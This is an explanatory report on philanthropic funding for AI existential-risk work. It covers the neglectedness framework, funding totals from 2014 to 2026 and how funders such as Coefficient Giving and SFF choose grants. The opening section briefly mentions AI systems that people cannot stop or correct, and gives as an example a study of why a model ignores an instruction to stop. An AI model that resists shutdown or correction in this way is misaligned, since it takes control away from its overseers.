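# Donations to AI existential-risk organisations: what they pay for, and whether AI safety is neglected

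## What does it mean to call AI safety neglected?

AI existential risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety is the work of reducing this risk. Some of that work depends on donations, and the usual case for donating is that the risk is large and AI safety is neglected, meaning it gets few resources relative to what it could use.

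In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of the topic, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, thought it plausible that people will build AI systems this century that can do many or even all of the cognitive tasks humans do. The benefits could be enormous, but Open Philanthropy warned that someone might also build an agent whose values conflict with humanity's interests, and that progress might be too fast for society to prepare. Researchers who take extinction seriously add that people may be unable to stop or correct a system that plans and organises better than they do, and that extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Other researchers consider all this remote. Grantmakers often call such AI *transformative*. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's co-founder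 Holden Karnofsky (2016) reserved the term for AI that brings about a change comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Donors pay for several kinds of AI safety work. *Research* mostly means technical research on making AI systems trustworthy, robust and controllable, which is how Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* summarises one funder's aims. One example is a study of why a model ignores an instruction to stop. *Governance work* concerns the rules, institutions and agreements under which people build and use AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for governance projects covers law and international coordination, among other things, so a lawyer who works out how countries could verify a treaty on AI would fit. *Field-building* is spending meant to increase the number, skill or organisation of people working on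 a problem. It could pay for a course that prepares physicists for AI safety research. Funders also call it capacity building, as in *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*.

*Advocacy* tries to change what governments, companies or the public do. Pressing legislators to require safety tests is advocacy, while working out what the tests should contain is governance work, though one organisation often does both. Donors like advocacy for its leverage. Karnofsky (2014) argued in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* that governments have far more money and power than philanthropists, so funding policy work might do as much good per dollar as the best direct aid.

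### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The technical use of "neglected" goes back to GiveWell Labs, a research project of the charity evaluator GiveWell that later became Open Philanthropy. The project's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2012) says that most big foundations choose their causes "from the heart" and start thinking hard only afterwards. It suggests, as a guess, that the choice of cause explains most of the variation in how much good a philanthropist does. It describes a good cause as one with a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, few people able to close that gap by other means, and few strong philanthropists already at work. But it also counts in a cause's favour that existing funders keep finding excellent projects, because there is then probably room for more money.

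Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, described a search for causes with unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. By 2014 he had named three criteria: importance, tractability and crowdedness. He warned that crowdedness covers several questions, since a policy area can have plenty of academic research and hardly any think-tank work.

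The criteria became quantities in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours developed with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. What a donor wants to know is the good done by one extra dollar. The framework breaks this into a product:

> **Good done per extra dollar** = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

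The terms, from left to right, are importance, tractability and neglectedness (80,000 Hours calls the first two "scale" and "solvability"). "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once above a division sign and once below, so they cancel, leaving good done ÷ extra dollar. In a talk, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), then at Oxford, conceded that the factorisation is mathematically trivial but defended it because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

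As an invented example, suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 50 units of good, and that increasing resources by 1% solves 0.1% of the problem. An extra $1 million increases the budget of a $10 million field by 10%, which solves 1% of the problem and does 50 units of good. In a $1 billion field with the same importance and tractability, the same $1 million increases the budget by 0.1%, which solves 0.01% of the problem and does half a unit of good. This hundredfold difference comes entirely from the size of the existing budgets, and it would disappear if the larger field's problem were a hundred times as important.

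80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, on which two points represent a factor of ten. A field with $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one with $1 billion scores 4. The organisation is reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another only when their total scores differ by 4 or more, so budgets alone would have to differ about a hundredfold to settle a comparison.

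The budget also has to cover the same problem as the importance estimate. A donor who measures the importance of all AI risk but counts only the money for one kind of technical research will make the problem look more neglected than it is. Self-interested work complicates the count, because an AI company that makes its product more reliable may reduce the risk unintentionally. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and accounts for it under tractability, reasoning that extra direct spending makes less difference where others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

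### Why the next dollar does less in a bigger field

The three-factor product is true by definition. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* calls it assumption-free and notes that it is uninformative on its own about the prospects of future work. The conclusion that money goes further in small fields also requires an assumption of logarithmic returns, which means that tractability stays roughly constant as a field grows, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. If progress equals a × ln(R) + b, where R is the resources already in the field and a and b are constants, then the progress from one more dollar is the derivative, a ÷ R, so marginal value is inversely proportional to current spending.

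Why should returns be logarithmic? Cotton-Barratt gave an argument from ignorance in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Take a problem that yields completely once total spending reaches some threshold, and not before. Nobody knows the threshold, even to within a factor of ten. A reasonable way to represent this is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude between a lowest plausible figure x and a highest plausible figure y. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

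> ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

and the chance that one more dollar brings success is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x)). Let x be $1 million and y be $1 billion. Going from $10 million to $20 million adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $100 million to $200 million adds the same 10 points at ten times the price.

Cotton-Barratt had a different argument for research fields, which contain many problems. If the problems' difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and people start with the easy ones, then each further batch of similar benefit will take about ten times the resources of the last. He tested this in a spreadsheet of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Logarithmic returns imply that an extra unit of resources achieves a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. The spreadsheet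 gave a similar figure, about a quarter, when he assumed that researchers know nothing about difficulty and work on every problem at once.

Drug development offers some evidence for logarithmic returns. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while the resources behind them grew exponentially, although Cotton-Barratt allowed that other causes may contribute. He also expected the rule to fail at the beginning and end of a field. A study he cites, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, used the number of first-rate contributors as a rough measure of progress and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones. If a field as young as AI safety follows the square-root relationship, a budget a hundred times larger cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of ten, rather than the factor of a hundred that logarithmic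 returns would imply.

Research builds on all earlier research, so "current spending" in these formulas should strictly mean the total to date. People usually compare annual budgets because they are easier to find. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, showed when the shortcut works. If spending grows at a steady rate, the total to date is roughly the annual figure divided by the growth rate, so a field that spends $10 million a year and grows by 10% a year has spent about $100 million altogether. He ended with a formula for quick estimates:

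> value of an extra dollar ≈ (B × p) ÷ (R × ln(y ÷ z))

Here B is the yearly benefit of having a solution, R is annual spending, z is spending to date, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. In his example of nuclear fusion, annual spending is $5 billion, a solution is worth $1,000 billion a year, and the chance of success is 50% by the time total spending reaches 100 times the amount spent to date. Each extra dollar then yields about $22 in benefits.

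The formula helps explain why arguments about where to give so often depend on neglectedness. If success in fusion requires 1,000 times today's total instead of the estimated 100, the logarithm rises from 4.6 to 6.9 and the answer falls by a third. But a tenfold error in the figure for annual spending makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than importance and neglectedness, provided a solution is possible and might be within reach.

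Fusion is an imperfect guide to AI risk because an extra dollar for fusion brings a lasting benefit forward, whereas a solution to AI risk has to arrive before the dangerous systems do. On Cotton-Barratt's model, the chance of that depends on all the money that reaches the field by then, including money other donors have yet to give. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to handle future effort. This is a current problem for AI safety. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the grantmaker EA Funds describes its new fund as a bet that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive.

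### Why a serious problem might attract little money

Low spending can also mean that other people looked at a problem and sensibly gave up, as with perpetual motion machines. 80,000 Hours therefore treats neglectedness as a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons, and advocates of AI safety funding need to explain what those reasons are.

In 2012, Open Philanthropy gave most of an explanation for why AI safety would be neglected, though it didn't discuss AI. Its staff wrote that most of the good in the world comes about without philanthropy, because people buy what they need or press their governments for it. That leaves philanthropy with causes that have neither customers nor a constituency, including "global public goods with long time horizons". A lower risk of extinction is one of these public goods. It protects everyone, including those who paid nothing, so each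 person and each country has a reason to let others pay. No company can sell it to individual customers. Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born, so they can't pay or vote for it.

Habits of mind may make the neglect worse. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* notes that people tend to support causes whose victims they can see in the news, and that they rarely prepare for novel disasters. For example, they buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake. A donor who cares about future generations more than most people do can take advantage of this neglect. 80,000 Hours reasons that someone who values a thing X times as much as the average person should expect to have about X times the impact, by their own standards, by working on it.

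### The argument step by step

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky applied the three criteria to AI. He judged that the cause had "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability" and announced that Open Philanthropy would make it a major priority that year.

1. AI might cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and the probability is high enough that reducing it would do a great deal of good.
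2. Useful work on reducing the risk is available, and money can pay for more of it.
3. Few resources go to this work, relative to the size of the risk and to what the work could use.
4. Returns diminish roughly logarithmically, so an extra dollar achieves more where few dollars came before it.
5. Therefore an extra dollar for AI safety does more good, in expectation, than an extra dollar for most other causes.

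This conclusion applies only to the next dollar. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes this marginal priority from absolute priority, which is how much the world should spend on a problem in total. Society might be right to spend far more on climate change than on AI safety even if the next dollar would do more good in AI safety. AI safety could also deserve a very large total and have already received it, in which case the next dollar should go elsewhere.

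A donor can also reject premise 3 and still give. Coefficient Giving reports in *Strategic Cause Selection*, a rewritten version of the 2012 article, that it now puts significantly more weight on importance than on the other criteria, and will work on a cause that is not neglected if it is important enough. A donor who rejects premise 3 needs a different reason to expect much from the next dollar, such as knowing the field well enough to spot good projects that other funders have missed.

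## How much money goes to AI safety, and who gives it?

Premise 3 of the argument, that few resources go to AI safety, was easy to defend in 2017, when the field had about $10 million a year. Philanthropic funders gave a little over $500 million in 2025 and will probably commit between $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. All these totals are rough, because nobody keeps official accounts for the field and the people who add up the money have counted different things.

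### From 2014 to 2024

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the fullest early count, puts funding at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, did almost all of the work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes.

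The count covers the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It excludes near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science research on verifying and controlling software, though some of that research might turn out to help. It records money in the year people did the work, which isn't always the year of the grant. For a round of grants that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awarded in 2015, it includes none of the money in that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, based on assumptions about when the recipients spent it.

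Researchers inside AI companies are counted at an assumed cost of about $300,000 each per year, including overheads and computing. A researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI might therefore cost about ten times as much as before, which would raise recorded spending even if the amount of research stayed the same. Several researchers moved to companies in 2016, and some of that year's growth reflects their salaries.

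80,000 Hours used a slightly lower figure of $9 million, which Sadoff quotes and criticises in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*. An early 80,000 Hours announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, put funding at "well under $10 million a year". The difference between $9 million and $10.5 million matters little, because the higher figure was based on a loose guess about how fast research centres could hire. It also left out a new centre under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Future of Life Institute's next round of grants.

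Later counts mostly add up what funders give rather than what organisations spend. The Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many organisations that received money after mid-August had to return it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4 million.

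Public grant records and announced programmes for 2024 add up to about $111 million, including $64 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $13 million from SFF. The funders' own figures are now much higher. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million for 2024 across technical AI safety, security and field-building. SFF's total for 2024 is $41 million, though some of that went to other causes. Using these two figures instead raises the 2024 total to about $243 million.

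Most of the difference comes from definitions. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical AI safety grants for 2024 at $46 million, so most of the $168 million must have gone to security and field-building.

### The funders in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's commitments for technical safety, security and field-building more than doubled to $351 million in 2025. Within that total, technical safety funding rose to $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving expects its commitments across the three areas to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

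Forecasts of next year's funding deserve little trust, even when they come from the funder. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping to create new organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. Six months later, the funder was on course to nearly triple its commitments.

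The best single source on the other funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a platform for funding projects in public, updates the bulletin regularly and warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
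|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker | 409 | 1,000 | Funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser | 60 | 200 | Estimate; matches a former target |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 | Upper end of its plans |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | not given | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
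| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Runs grant rounds for Tallinn and others | 35 | 64 | Funder's own figure |
| Lightcone Commons | New platform for joint grant rounds | 0 | 45 | Expected size of first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | about 15 | 40 | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Manifund | Funding platform | 6 | 8 | Estimate |
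| Transformative AI Fund | Formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact and GTR AI Safety Fund | Smaller funders | 0 (BlueDot only) | 21 | Estimate |
| **Sum of the rows** | | **about 566** | **about 1,852** | |

Some of the larger 2026 entries are uncertain. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", its term for work on protecting society from AI's harms. By November it had not published a list of these grants, and there is even less evidence for the other $120 million of the estimate. Astralis had raised about $60 million of its $100 million target by August. Macroscopic said it would donate up to $100 million, but it also funds animal welfare and work on democracy.

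The choice of method can greatly change an estimate, as with Longview's giving in 2026. Its former hiring materials gave a target of $200 million for the year, but a running total on its website rose by about $177 million in the first half, and doubling that gives roughly $350 million. Doubling is unreliable because a large donation can arrive in any month.

A cautious total is just under $1.5 billion. It counts only the $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation and the $60 million from Astralis, holds Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels, and leaves the other rows of the table unchanged. This is the lower end of the range at the start of this section, and the sum of the table is the upper end. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of either total, down from about 72% of Manifund's total for 2025.

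The field depends on fewer people than the number of funders suggests. Moskovitz also paid for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn paid for the rest. Both men are among the donors to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving has begun to raise more money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It directed over $200 million from these other donors in 2025, but that sum covers all its causes, and it doesn't say how much went to AI.

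### What the totals count

Nearly all the recent figures are commitments, which can take years to spend. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the research non-profit Redwood Research. These grants add about $138 million to the commitments for 2026 but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) likewise reports a year's commitments to a research organisation, not its budget for that year.

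Suppose, for illustration, that grantees spend half of each commitment in the year they receive it and half in the next. Coefficient Giving's grantees would then have spent about $260 million in 2025, against commitments of $351 million, and $675 million in 2026, against commitments of $1 billion. The faster a funder's commitments grow, the more they exceed what grantees spend in the same year. The 2017 count assigned money to the year of the work, so comparing its $10.5 million with $1.85 billion in 2026 exaggerates the growth of the field.

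This may also explain why Coefficient Giving's own figures seem inconsistent. In an interview summarised in The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Berger said the organisation would give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else. Yet his colleagues expect to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety alone, and by September they had put over $150 million into biosecurity. The figures are consistent if Berger was counting money paid out during the year and his colleagues were counting money promised. Or he may have been rounding.

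Double counting is easier to correct. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which granted a total of $6.7 million that year, so adding the two funders' totals counts some dollars twice. The funders in the 2026 table also overlap. The Tactical Opportunities Fund had made $2.8 million of its grants through Manifund by November, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

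The largest possible overlap is between Coefficient Giving and the other projects that Moskovitz funds. If Coefficient Giving's forecast already includes his $29 million for SFF, about $5 million for Lightcone Commons and everything that BlueDot Impact gives away, all the known overlaps come to about $50 million, or less than 3% of the 2026 total. Manifund is therefore probably right that double counting makes little difference to the total.

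Unpublished grants matter more. On 1 November 2026 the public database of Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed 75 grants for the year, worth $240.6 million. It omitted three commitments worth about as much in total: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; the Redwood Research money; and $10 million for a new institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. A researcher who relied on the database would conclude that Coefficient Giving's AI funding was falling in 2026.

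Public records can also produce a total that is too high. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is the sum of two funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Some grants from the second fund may have little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million covers technical safety, security and field-building, a description that does not mention governance or advocacy. Both numbers are correct, but using the smaller one as a total for AI safety may leave out policy work. Replacing $409 million with $351 million in the table would make the 2025 sum about $508 million.

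Several funders also define AI safety broadly. The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience includes defences against biological threats and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic funds research on the welfare of AI systems. Only part of this money reduces the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and Manifund cannot tell how much.

Investments will make AI safety funding even harder to define. Coefficient Giving has begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it keeps no financial interest in them. The foundation reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The same money could then be counted twice, as funding for AI safety and as a gift to fight malaria.

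### Totals from the field's critics

Critics of AI safety have also published totals, usually to argue that a few rich donors paid to make the public afraid of AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried had together given more than $1 billion to work on existential risk from AI.

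This figure is plausible as a total for many years. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million for 2024 and 2025, SFF gave another $109 million from 2023 to 2025, and both had been giving for years before that. Treating the figure as an annual budget would overstate 2025 funding by a factor of about two.

Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 has a much higher total, $2.879 billion. It combines past grants, which may cover many years; transfers between organisations, which count the same dollar more than once; and projected giving, which may never arrive. Manifund's columns for 2025 and 2026 add up to $2.4 billion, so a total that mixes several years can easily approach $2.9 billion even if no single year comes close. The map may still be a fair guide to which donors support which groups, but it doesn't show how much the field spends in a year, which is the figure the argument about neglectedness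 needs.

The Bull Moose Project, a political advocacy group, claimed that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's report of these figures deceptive. Coefficient Giving's total spending supports the complaint. According to The Next Web, it has directed about $7 billion since 2014 to all its causes, including malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so $5.9 billion is far too large to be money for AI safety alone. The Bull Moose Project also counted $611 million in gifts to political candidates, AI safety organisations and groups that do not disclose their donors, which is closer to what the funders themselves report.

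### Governments and AI companies

Philanthropic totals leave out public money. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, though it was unclear how many years the money had to cover. In the United States, a draft bill would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body with a similar job. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes strong opposition to the bill among House Democrats, so it may not pass.

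The two institutes together cost somewhere between $50 million and $150 million a year, if the British money lasted three or four years and the American centre has less than the bill would give it. This is a guess based on an old announcement and a proposed law, and the true figure could be well outside the range. Government institutes also work on security problems that have little to do with extinction, and some of their money comes from private sources. The UK institute's Alignment Project is a pooled research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published how much each gave.

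University spending is even harder to estimate. For 2023, estimates of what academics spent on AI safety ranged from $220,000 to $64 million. The low figure includes only researchers close to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, while the high figure adds a share of related work by other academics. Grants from public science agencies can also include private money. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024.

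The largest omission is probably safety work inside AI companies. Estimates usually multiply the number of safety staff by their average salary, then double the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture in 2023, this gave about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). The doubling is rough, since total costs were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. AI companies probably spend more on computing than either organisation.

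That estimate is far too low for 2026. Berger writes that people who take safety jobs at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. If each cost $2 million a year in total, fewer than 300 safety staff would cost as much as all the philanthropic grants of 2025. In-house spending is therefore probably several hundred million dollars a year and may exceed a billion, but this figure could be several times too high or too low. The companies decide which of their staff count as safety staff, and much of their work also makes products more reliable and easier to sell.

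A still wider definition would count whole companies. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, describes a safe superintelligence as its only product. It has raised $8 billion, more than four times the philanthropic total for 2026, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). Its investors are paying for AI that is both more capable and safer, and outsiders cannot tell how the company divides the money between the two. Counting all of it as safety funding would therefore include money spent on the race to build superintelligence.

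## How do donors choose what to fund?

Few of the large donors to AI safety pick projects themselves. Dustin Moskovitz relies mainly on the staff of Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn on panels of outside evaluators recruited for SFF. Other donors give to small funds, or to individuals who make grants on their behalf. Some wealthy people take advice but make the final decision themselves. Who evaluates the projects can affect which ones get funded, because one group may favour a project that another would never notice.

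### Staff-led grants at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, though it sometimes invites applications. Its *Grantmaking Process* sets out the usual steps. A staff member, the grant investigator, talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they are interested, the investigator spends one to three months finding out what the grantee would do, what could go wrong and how it would use grants of different sizes. This takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator then writes a fuller case, and senior staff normally decide within two weeks.

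Coefficient Giving generally recommends grants to a partner such as Good Ventures, which carries out legal checks and transfers the money. More than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approve go ahead. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for individuals and American non-profits, and 76 days for universities outside the United States. The investigator then typically asks for an update about every six months. A grantee who later wants more money goes through another investigation.

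This procedure gives one person time to understand an organisation well, and sometimes to persuade it to attempt more. It works poorly for small projects, because a $10,000 grant isn't worth months of staff time. It also favours people the staff already know or are likely to hear about.

In 2026 the AI and biosecurity teams sped up the procedure. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and investigations are shorter. Staff approved the $10 million for the new mathematicians' institute 12 days after their first conversation with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. Grants are also larger. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Coefficient Giving argues that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use the new donations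 it expects. It also describes staff time as the main limit on its impact, so a shorter investigation leaves time for another grant.

Whether the extra speed is worth the risk depends heavily on how soon the work has to be finished. Suppose one more review delays a $10 million grant by two months and has a 5% chance of stopping a grant that would have achieved nothing. On average, the review saves $500,000. If the work can be useful for only three years, a two-month delay loses one-eighteenth of its value, or about $530,000 after excluding the 5% of grants that would have achieved nothing. The review then roughly breaks even. If the work has ten years, the delay loses about $160,000 and the review is clearly worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and they leave out grants that do harm. Including those grants would strengthen the case for review.

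Coefficient Giving hasn't published how often the extra reviewers stopped bad grants, which would settle the matter. The 99.5% figure doesn't help, because it covers only grants that senior staff had already approved.

With fewer reviewers, grant decisions also rely more on each investigator's honesty about personal ties. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff have close links to the communities they fund. Investigators must list friends, partners, former employers and financial interests that might affect a grant. The legal team can then recommend that an investigator tell the other approvers about the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. These rules are sensible, but in a small field the independent reviewer may know the grantee too. Because Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the field's philanthropic money, other funders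 would struggle to make up for its mistakes.

### The S-process

Tallinn instead gives through the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to recommend grants. He developed it with the researcher Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure. *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains that the S stands for "simulation". Evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, estimate how much good each extra dollar given to an applicant would do, rather than voting on applications. Software then uses these estimates to calculate how much each applicant gets.

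These statements are marginal value curves. Each curve starts at the value of the applicant's first dollar and falls to zero where more money would be useless. In the 2021 version of the software, evaluators set those two figures and how much the curve bends between them. Each evaluator controls a share of the budget, and the software simulates the evaluators taking turns to spend their shares. On each turn, a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) goes from one evaluator's share to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most, given what the applicant has already received from anyone. The evaluators argue about the result, change their curves and run the simulation again, repeating this until the last meeting. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, so that those he trusts more direct more money, and can adjust the final amounts.

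Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $500,000 each to allocate. A research lab, a training course and an advocacy campaign have applied for money. The evaluators take turns allocating $100,000 at a time, an amount chosen to keep the example short. The table shows the value each evaluator places on each successive $100,000.

| Applicant and evaluator | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
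| Lab, Ana | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Lab, Ben | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Course, Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Course, Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Campaign, Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Campaign, Ben | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Ana goes first and gives the lab its first $100,000, which she values at 10. Ben would have valued that grant at 9, but he values the lab's second $100,000 at only 7, so he funds the campaign, which he values at 8. Ana's next two turns also go to the lab. On her fourth turn, she values the lab's next $100,000 at 4 and the course's first $100,000 at 5, so she funds the course. She returns to the lab on her fifth turn. Ben prefers the campaign every time. The lab ends up with $400,000, the course with $100,000 and the campaign with $500,000. If Ben had gone first, $100,000 would have moved from the campaign to the course, but if each turn were $1,000, the order would hardly matter.

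The campaign gets half the money even though Ana thinks it worthless. SFF wants this result, and says its process generally favours applicants that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A committee that required agreement would have funded only the lab. But under SFF's process, one evaluator's bad judgement can also get a project funded, unless the others talk that evaluator out of it.

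Ben rated the lab highest but paid none of its costs. An evaluator could exploit this by hiding some enthusiasm for a popular applicant and leaving others to pay. Applicants also have an incentive to exaggerate how much money they could use. Suppose one applicant says it could use $1 million and another says $200,000. For each, the first dollar is worth 10, and the value of further dollars falls in a straight line to zero at the amount requested. If the money runs out when the next dollar is worth 5, each gets half of what it asked for, so the first gets five times as much. Evaluators can correct for this only if they have time to question the applicants' figures.

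### The 2025 round and its limits

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve evaluators in its 2025 round, six in a main track and three each in tracks on freedom and fairness. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), they recommended $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million SFF had forecast. SFF expected to distribute slightly more, $34.92 million, because some advance payments exceeded the later recommendations. About $9.7 million of the total depended on recipients attracting donations from others. Roughly 86% of the money went to work on AI, judging by what the recipients had done in the previous two years, and most of the rest went to biosecurity and a mixture of other causes.

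The amount recommended for an organisation can depend heavily on a few evaluators. Of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), $1.56 million came from the freedom track's three evaluators and only $46,000 from the main track. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was an evaluator in the main track. The rules in force in 2021 barred evaluators from funding organisations with which they had a conflict of interest, and the main track's small share is consistent with that.

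SFF also added an artificial evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone else's. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research organisation FAR.AI and nothing for MIRI. It probably helps organisations that many evaluators like but few rank first. Those organisations can end up short of money in Ana and Ben's version of the process.

The greatest weakness of the process is that evaluators have too little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an evaluator four times, described the 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). SFF expects evaluators to spend 30 hours on a round, and more than 200 applications remained after an initial filter. Divided equally, that is about nine minutes each, but evaluators skim most applications and study a few. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours, and still wrote that the process was "clearly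 breaking down". He remains in favour of it overall, and said he would gladly have seen his choices receive far more money than the round had.

A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes months. To get money to some applicants sooner, SFF uses speculation grants, advances that selected people can approve before the round ends. SFF deducts the advance from the final recommendation, but if the evaluators recommend less than that, the applicant still keeps the full advance. By the time of its 2025 announcement, SFF had already paid out $6.15 million of the recommended money this way.

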